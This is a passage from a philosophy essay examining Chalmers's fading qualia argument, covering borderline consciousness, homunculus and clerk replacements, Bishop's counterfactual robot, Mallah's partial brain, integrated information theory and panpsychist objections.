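A reader who accepts holism may still doubt that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be brighter or dimmer but is on if it glows at all. He accepts that experience comes in degrees of intensity but denies that claims about whether someone is conscious come in degrees of truth. Mogensen's account of Joe, however, requires the claim that Joe is conscious to become gradually less true while his experience stays just as intense.

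Simon argues that for every borderline case there must be a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a person's height of 5 feet 10 inches can, in some contexts, show why they are a borderline case of "tall". He thinks that no physical description could do this for consciousness, assuming we can conceive of zombies, beings physically like us that have no experience. If we are told that Joe has 60 percent of his neurons, we can still coherently imagine that he has no experience at all, so the description does not show that his case is borderline.

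Michael Antony reaches a similar conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), which lists four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that the concept of a conscious state fails to meet some of them. To conceive of borderline baldness, we imagine a row of people with less and less hair. Antony thinks that consciousness has no counterpart to hair. Having a point of view, for instance, is already enough for consciousness, and a series of brains would be relevant only to someone who already accepts a theory about how brains matter to consciousness.

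Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, replies that these arguments show at most a limit in our grasp of the concept. People in 1500 might have thought that there were borderline cases between lead and gold but none between living and lifeless things, and they would have been roughly wrong about both. He also argues that borderline consciousness seems inconceivable because we try to imagine it by asking what it would be like, when it is not determinately like anything. Insisting on an answer therefore excludes everything but clear cases. Geoffrey Hall has criticized Antony and Simon on different grounds, concerning the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge.

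Schwitzgebel argues for indeterminacy on the ground that the alternatives are worse. Unless nothing is conscious or everything is, either a sharp boundary or a gray area must separate conscious systems from unconscious ones. Most scientific theories connect consciousness with things that come in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns, and none of these has an obvious point for a sharp boundary. Mogensen makes the same argument from evolution. Humans evolved gradually from the first single-celled organisms, and he finds it incredible that one generation was conscious and its parents were not.

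One way to keep a sharp boundary is to suppose that consciousness begins with the smallest possible amount, which Schwitzgebel compares to owning a single penny. He objects that it is hard to find a creature with so little. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, its visual experience is presumably more than one gray dot. The objection is stronger for the last stages of Chalmers's series, where experience is supposed to shrink almost to nothing in a brain that still processes the game in full human detail. Schwitzgebel's reasoning makes it more natural to expect a rich experience that is indeterminately present in such a brain than a faint one that is clearly present.

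According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, which discusses Michael Tye's 2021 book, Tye thinks that consciousness must be vague if it depends on complex physical states, but also that it cannot be vague because nobody can conceive of a borderline case. He tries to resolve this conflict by supposing that the basic particles of matter already have a simple form of consciousness, which certain arrangements pass on to the whole. The reviewer objects that it is vague which arrangements qualify, so the problem returns, and that Tye should have considered more seriously that consciousness might be vague. The belief that it cannot be vague may be left over from dualism, much as people once thought life had no borderline cases because they believed in a vital force.

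Mogensen claims that assuming consciousness is sharp comes close to begging the question, because "brain activity" is obviously vague, but this overstates his case. Simon's argument does not assume that organization is enough for consciousness, and it would count against most functionalist theories as much as against biological ones. For example, Schwitzgebel points out in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that information might only partly enter a system's global workspace, which would leave functionalists with borderline cases too. The possibility of borderline consciousness is therefore a problem for most parties to the dispute. But they usually expect to find it in simple animals, in fetuses or on the edge of sleep, whereas Mogensen needs it to occur in someone who is following a basketball game and talking about it.

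The word "conscious" might also be vague about what kind of property it refers to. Schwitzgebel describes the philosopher David Papineau's view that the word may not determine whether it refers to a state of neurons or to the functional state that normally accompanies it. Papineau compares it to a term for whale oil after a petroleum product that looks and works the same has come into use. On this view, Robot itself would be an indeterminate case, so Chalmers's opponent could not assume at the start that Robot clearly lacks experience. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness is vague in this way, and Mogensen's reply requires only that a single kind of property have an unclear boundary.

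### Joe's claim to be conscious

Joe still says that he is plainly conscious, which is not true on Mogensen's account. Mogensen sees no new problem in this, because Robot says the same, and everyone who considers the biological view has already accepted that Robot is wrong. Chalmers's coherence premise generalizes from familiar conscious subjects, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of indeterminate consciousness. Chalmers could extend the premise to any subject who is not clearly unconscious, but no evidence from ordinary people would support the extension.

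Joe's mistake is also fairly small. With 80 percent of his neurons left, "I am conscious" is true on four of the five cut-offs, but he is wrong to think the matter is beyond doubt. He is mistaken about whether a word clearly applies to him, whereas Chalmers's original Joe was wrong about whether he was in agony or had a mild twinge.

Few things seem more certain to people than their own consciousness, and most would say they know they are conscious without knowing anything about their brains. If Mogensen is right, attending to one's experience cannot establish that it is determinately there, because Joe attends in the same way and reaches the same conclusion. People could be sure that they are determinately conscious only if they also knew what was inside their heads. A defender of the biological view can accept this without contradicting any premise of Chalmers's argument, but must give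 up the idea that introspection alone could show people that they are determinately conscious.

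## The same reasoning applied to other replacements

Chalmers's six premises do not rely on any special property of silicon, so a critic can test the argument by looking for another replacement that leads, by similar steps, to a conclusion nobody should accept.

### Neurons replaced by people

In one case Chalmers describes, surgeons replace each neuron with a tiny person, or homunculus, instead of a chip. The homunculus keeps track of the neuron's incoming signals and sends a signal whenever the neuron would have fired. For readers who object to tiny people, he suggests people of normal size who stay outside the body and communicate with it by radio. Once every neuron has been replaced this way, the system is essentially Block's radio-linked population. If that system had no experience, a subject halfway through the replacements would be as badly wrong about their own experience as Joe.

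Chalmers then reduces the number of people. One homunculus takes over a neighbor's job and keeps written records of the state of each neuron. This continues until a single clerk does all the work, much like the man in Searle's example who follows a rule book. Chalmers accepts that this system would have experiences too, even though its organization is now a pattern among marks on paper. The experiences would not be the clerk's, since he is only "a sort of causal facilitator".

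If the clerk took one second to update each record, and every record needed updating for each thousandth of a second of brain activity, updating all 100 billion records once would take about 3,200 years. One second of the basketball game would take about 3.2 million years, and the body and the game would have to slow down to match. Chalmers's definition of functional organization does not specify how long a state lasts, so the clerk's system still qualifies as an isomorph. If its experience had faded just because it was slow, it would still judge that the uniforms looked vivid, and Chalmers could object to this case as he objects to Joe's.

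Many readers will be more confident that a clerk's records feel nothing than that the premises are all true, so they can reject a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. If someone is 99 percent sure that the records feel nothing, the probabilities they assign to each of the six premises being false must add up to at least 99 percent, an average of at least 16.5 percent each. If most of that doubt is about the coherence premise, the argument about silicon is weaker too, because it relies on the same premise.

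One could also doubt that the clerk's system is a true isomorph. Neurons act on their neighbors more or less directly, whereas one record can affect another only through the clerk. This difference doesn't matter under Chalmers's definition, because both systems follow the same rules. Someone who thinks that experience requires parts to act on one another directly can reject his definition and still accept that chips wired together like neurons would be conscious. The clerk example is therefore a better objection to Chalmers's definition of organization than to his claim that Joe is implausible.

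### Deleting what a robot never uses

A system's functional organization depends partly on counterfactuals, which are facts about what it would have done with different inputs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses a variation on Chalmers's argument to argue that these counterfactuals cannot matter to experience.

Bishop starts with a machine that Alan Turing described. Its wheel has three positions and clicks forward once a second unless someone applies a brake. A lamp lights when the wheel is in position 3.

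| Brake | Next position from 1 | Next position from 2 | Next position from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| On | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the brake stays off, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and never uses the bottom row. Someone who knew this in advance could delete that row without changing anything that happened. The remaining table has so little structure that a car's odometer could match it. As the odometer counts from 1 to 6, we can let 1 and 4 stand for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used mappings like this to argue that every ordinary physical system goes through the states of every machine that takes no input.

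Bishop then imagines a robot whose program copies the fine-grained organization of a conscious being. For a fixed period, the robot looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its color. Bishop deletes the branches of the program that the robot does not take, one by one, until the robot can only go through one fixed sequence of states, like the bulbs on a timer that imitated the toy system with the lamp and lever.

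If counterfactuals matter to experience, the robot's experience of bright red must change at some point during the deletions. But each deletion removes only a sequence of states that the robot would not have entered anyway. Bishop finds it implausible that this could affect what the robot experiences, so he concludes that the last robot's experience would be the same as the first one's. Any physical system can match the last robot's sequence of states, so if the first robot is conscious, every physical system is too. He takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

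Bishop borrows Chalmers's gradual series but objects to the intermediate cases for a different reason. Chalmers objects that Joe would be rational but badly wrong about his own experience, whereas Bishop objects that idle branches would be affecting the robot's experience. If Bishop is right that idle branches cannot matter, he could delete all of them at once, so the small steps add nothing to his argument.

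Chalmers answered Bishop on his website, and Mallah quotes the reply in *The partial brain thought experiment*. Chalmers says the deletions would plausibly destroy the system's beliefs gradually, so the fading qualia argument, which relies on preserving those beliefs, does not apply. On a functional account, believing that the square is red includes being ready to say something else if it turned green, but the last robot would still report red. The intermediate robots are not isomorphs of the first one, and the same-judgment premise may be false of them.

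Bishop considers the objection that the last robot is only a clockwork toy, because it no longer responds to what is in front of it. He replies that a fault could also make the first robot unresponsive. If the memory that stores its camera image were stuck on a red square, it would report red whatever it faced. But its program and the data it read would be the same as when it faced a real red square, so its experience should be too, much as a person might hallucinate red. This shows that experience can survive a loss of contact with the outside world, but not that it could survive the deletions, because the faulty robot's program would still respond differently if someone changed the stored image.

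### Whether unused capacities can matter

In a 2006 conference talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley rejects Bishop's assumption that a physicalist cannot appeal to counterfactuals. Ordinary physical explanation depends on them. For example, an engineer who calls a bridge strong means partly that it would hold a heavier load than it is carrying. Chrisley adds that Bishop's argument would prove too much, because if counterfactual differences could not explain anything, computational states could not even explain what computers do. He also points out that two systems with different capacities must differ in some actual way, as Bishop's robots do, since one contains program code that the other lacks.

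Chrisley also suggests how a capacity might contribute to an experience as it happens. According to some theories, seeing an object involves expecting how it would look if one moved. Chrisley understands such an expectation as a disposition to produce the computational state that corresponds to the sensation the movement would bring. Deleting the robot's unused responses might remove its expectations and so change what it sees. If so, scientists who look for the basis of an experience only in the brain's activity at that moment will miss part of it.

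These replies show that there is nothing unscientific about counterfactuals, but they do not fully answer Bishop. The deleted code is an actual part of the first robot, but it does nothing during the run, so it is still hard to see why its presence should affect how red looks.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, offer a rule that answers this worry. They count a capacity as part of a system's organization only if the parts that carry it are active in producing the system's current state, which excludes idle backup machinery. They illustrate their approach with a machine that has two memory cells, *x* and *y*, each holding 0 or 1. At every tick, *x* takes the old value of *y*, while *y* takes the old value of *x* if the input is 0 and the opposite of that value if the input is 1. The machine's output is *x*.

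If both cells start at 0 and the input is always 1, the output is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. Forcing *y* to 0 at the second tick keeps the output at 0 for one extra tick and delays the rest of the sequence by one tick. A device that only plays back the stored sequence has no *y* to interfere with. The machine uses the same cells and gate whether the input is 0 or 1, so an engineer could remove its capacity to respond to an input of 0 only by rebuilding a part it also uses when the input is 1.

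A functionalist who applies Kanai and Ma's rule to Bishop's robot can agree that idle branches make no difference while insisting that capacities do. Deleting a separate, unused line of code removes nothing that counted, but removing a capacity changes a part that is in use. A brain is more like the two-cell machine than a list of instructions, because the same membrane that makes a neuron fire now would also make it respond to other signals.

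The rule creates a problem for Chalmers, however. Two systems could follow the same rules even if one had working parts that carry its capacities and the other had separate lines in a table. They would have the same organization by his definition, but according to Kanai and Ma, they could differ in ways that matter to consciousness. The rule also seems to exclude neurons that happen to stay silent throughout an experience, although most people would count them as part of the brain's organization.

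### A brain with parts missing

Mallah is a functionalist, but he does not think Chalmers's answer to Bishop covers every case. Suppose an engineer removes the unused responses only from the parts of the brain that handle vision and leaves the parts that form beliefs intact. The beliefs should survive, so Chalmers cannot say that they disappear along with the visual experience.

Mallah simplifies the case by removing the parts altogether. Something outside the brain supplies exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent, so the remaining neurons behave as they would have in a whole brain. In practice this would require an extraordinary coincidence or a complete record of the signals made in advance. Mallah finds it implausible that consciousness would vanish suddenly as the engineer removes more of the brain, and impossible that it would stay the same. He concludes that it would become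 partial but not necessarily dim.

Mallah gives the example of a person adding 23 and 45 in their head. With a whole brain, the person thinks that the sum is 68 and that there was no need to carry a one. If the engineer removes the parts that add the units and supplies their usual signals, the remaining thought is that twenty-something plus forty-something equals sixty-something, again with no need to carry. Nothing seems to be missing, because the remaining parts receive all their normal signals. Likewise, Mallah argues, a brain without its visual system would falsely believe that it was having visual experiences. For a functionalist, Bishop's clockwork parts are no better than missing ones, so Bishop's series should also end in partial consciousness.

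This patient is a problem for functionalists as well as for people who doubt that silicon can support experience, whereas Joe is a problem only for the doubters. A recording of a visual system's signals does not have the organization of a visual system, so a functionalist has little reason to expect it to support sight. Yet the neurons that form the patient's judgments are all in place, and the patient judges that the uniforms look vivid.

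A functionalist could reply that visual experience depends on later processing, which the patient still has. Mallah could then move the experiment to those later parts, but if they also do the judging, removing them would remove the judgment too. A better reply for Chalmers is that the patient is impaired, because a large part of the brain is missing and the patient would not react if a player put on a green jersey. Unlike Joe, the patient lacks the original person's organization, so the coherence premise does not cover this case.

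But this reply makes the premise less attractive. The neurons that form judgments do the same things whether their signals come from living tissue, chips or a recording. If the patient with the recording can be badly wrong and Joe cannot, the difference must be in how the source of the signals would have responded to a different game, which is outside the part of the brain that judges. The premise was attractive because someone who thinks clearly and pays attention seemed able to tell what they are experiencing. The patient also thinks clearly and pays attention during the run, so those abilities do not guarantee a correct judgment.

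The no-jump and coherence premises are general claims that anyone can apply to any of these cases. The cases differ in whether they meet the other conditions of Chalmers's argument:

| Change | Is every system an isomorph? | Does the subject in the middle judge as before? | Do all the subject's mechanisms have their normal causal roles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips replace neurons | Yes | Yes, on a functional account of belief | Yes |
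| People replace neurons | Yes | Yes, on the same account | Yes |
| One clerk keeps records | Yes, by Chalmers's definition | Yes, on the same account | Yes, by the same definition |
| Unused branches disappear | No | The words are the same, but the beliefs may not be | No |
| Parts disappear and their signals come from outside | No | Yes, while the parts that judge remain | No |

### Integrated information theory

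Some theories of consciousness imply that experience would fade in a replacement like Chalmers's. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Feedback loops raise Φ, and a system whose signals only travel forward has a Φ of zero even if it behaves exactly like one with loops. As Shanahan (2015) explains in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch conclude that an ordinary computer simulating a whole brain, synapse by synapse, would experience nothing. They expect its Φ to be very low because each transistor depends on only a few others.

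Integrated information theory allows silicon chips as a possible basis for experience, as Moon and Pae (2018) note in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, so it is not a version of the biological view. If the surgeons connected the chips to each other as the neurons had been, Φ might stay high throughout, so Shanahan changes the series. Tiny devices replace neurons and relay their signals to an outside computer, which also takes over the connections between the neurons it simulates. By the end, the feedback loops exist only in software. The computer corresponds to Chalmers's clerk, and its memory to the clerk's records. The theory therefore gives one developed reason to think that the clerk's system lacks the right organization.

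Shanahan says that Φ, and experience with it, would decline gradually in this series. The theory may also imply a sudden change, because it says that when candidate conscious systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose a whole brain has a Φ of 100, and the same brain without its visual system has a Φ of 60 (both figures are invented). As the visual system moves to the computer, the Φ of the whole falls, and when it drops just below 60, the smaller system becomes the conscious one. The amount of consciousness hardly changes at that moment, but it suddenly no longer includes sight. The patient can still hear the crowd and still says that the uniforms look vivid.

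Shanahan illustrates how strange this is by imagining that Tononi himself undergoes the procedure without knowing it. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. When he sees a scan of his own head, he can dismiss the scan, deny that he is conscious, or, as Shanahan expects, give up the view that a simulated brain experiences nothing. As with the scans of Joe's brain, this reaction would prove nothing about consciousness, since the real Tononi would react the same way.

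Shanahan also supposes that the procedure is reversible. Someone offers the real Tononi $10,000 to be tortured while his brain is a simulation, with the memory erased before his neurons take over again. If the theory is right, there would be no pain and no memory of any. Shanahan thinks that even a poor and dedicated believer would refuse. But someone who was 99 percent sure of the theory could reasonably refuse if being tortured was as bad as losing more than a million dollars, since a 1 percent chance of that would outweigh the payment. Refusing therefore shows that a person is not certain of the theory, but they may still believe it.

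A more serious difficulty is how people know that they are conscious. Tononi and Koch treat their own consciousness as the one thing they cannot doubt. Shanahan objects that nobody claims to be conscious because they have measured their own Φ. Because the same causal chain produces the claim in Tononi and in his twin, Shanahan cannot see why only one of them should count as knowing that he is conscious. A defender could answer, as Block does for biology, that the physical loops that make Φ high also help cause a living person's claims, while something else causes the twin's.

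Moon and Pae turn this difficulty into a paradox. If the theory is true, experience and judgment can be completely disconnected, so none of us can be certain that we are conscious. But the theory starts from that certainty, so if it is true, there is no reason to believe it. They also accuse its defenders of a double standard for treating some intuitions as axioms while dismissing the intuition that a rational person would notice their experience fading.

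The charge of a double standard is partly fair, but the paradox is overstated. A theory can start from the fact that people are conscious and still allow that a being without consciousness could claim to be conscious too. Its defenders must then give up the idea that introspection alone distinguishes them from such a being, as must everyone who thinks that Robot is possible and lacks experience.

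### A prediction that the patient would feel estranged

Bekkers and Ciaunica, in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, accept that experience would fade during the replacement. They regard experience as fundamental and hold that an individual subject must be a living system that continually produces and maintains itself. They predict that as chips replaced the neurons, the patient would behave the same throughout but feel increasingly detached, with thoughts that seemed mechanical or foreign, until only "a speaking automaton" remained. They add that it would count against their view if a patient with an all-silicon brain behaved as before and reported no change.

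These claims are hard to reconcile. If the chips do everything the neurons did, the patient is an isomorph and will report no change, so the test could only count against the theory. If the patient does report feeling detached, the chips have failed to copy the neurons, and Chalmers can explain the report as easily as Bekkers and Ciaunica can. A patient who felt detached but could not say so would be like Searle's patient, and it would be just as unclear where the new thoughts could come from.

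As partial support, Bekkers and Ciaunica point to artificial limbs. People who use them often find them unnatural at first, and one described the experience as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial limb does not send the brain the signals a living one would. Its users' experience changes along with its function, and they can report the change, as Chalmers expects.

Bekkers and Ciaunica also think a subject must have built itself up from simpler beginnings, whereas Chalmers's principle ignores history. Someone who thought only history mattered could accept that a patient stays conscious throughout the operation but deny that an identical Robot newly built in a factory has any experience. No stage of the operation would then produce someone like Joe. To reply, Chalmers would have to use the version of his series that consists of separate individuals, each built with fewer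 parts from a living person than the one before.

### Particles that physics cannot tell apart

Panpsychism is the view that mind is a basic feature of the physical world. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián considers a moderate version, on which basic particles are not conscious but have an inner nature that gives rise to consciousness when they are properly arranged. Physics describes what particles do but not this inner nature. Chalmers has been sympathetic to both this kind of view and organizational invariance, but Sebastián argues that the reasons for holding them conflict.

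One of Sebastián's arguments starts from the fact that isomorphs can be made of very different numbers and arrangements of particles. Suppose someone's neurons are replaced with parts that differ in this way. If experience disappears or changes, organizational invariance is false. If it stays the same, the particles' inner nature seems to have no role in determining what the experience is like. A panpsychist could answer that the inner nature determines whether there is any experience, and organization determines which kind. Sebastián replies that this answer gives up panpsychism's main attraction for many of its defenders. They want the inner nature of matter to fix every fact about experience, so that a world with the same matter could not contain different experiences.

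His other argument uses a new replacement. He imagines a world with two kinds of particle that behave identically, though only one kind has the inner nature that consciousness requires. Marta, who lives there, has a terrible headache. Surgeons use the other kind of particle to build a physical duplicate of the circuit responsible for her pain, and install it with a switch between the two circuits. When the duplicate takes over, her pain stops but she still believes that her head is throbbing. This replacement goes further than those in Chalmers's series, because the duplicate matches the original circuit in its chemistry as well as its organization.

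Sebastián argues that if panpsychism is true, no observation could rule out that we live in a world like Marta's. Panpsychists therefore lose their reason for thinking that fading and dancing qualia never occur, and with it their reason for accepting organizational invariance. He adds that his argument does not depend on the switch. In a discussion Sebastián attended, Chalmers said that the dancing qualia argument no longer persuaded him, because the upheaval of switching could explain a momentary mistake, whereas fading qualia would require "huge ongoing errors". Surgeons could produce an ongoing error in Marta by leaving the duplicate connected.

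The conflict is real but weaker than Sebastián suggests. He compares a panpsychist who dismisses Marta's world to someone who answers David Hume's doubts about induction by saying it is implausible that the sun will not rise tomorrow. By that standard, hardly any claim about the laws of nature would be justified. Chalmers offers only a plausibility argument, and a panpsychist can say that a world with one kind of electron is simpler than one with two kinds that nobody could distinguish. Sebastián allows that panpsychism and organizational invariance might both be true of the actual world.
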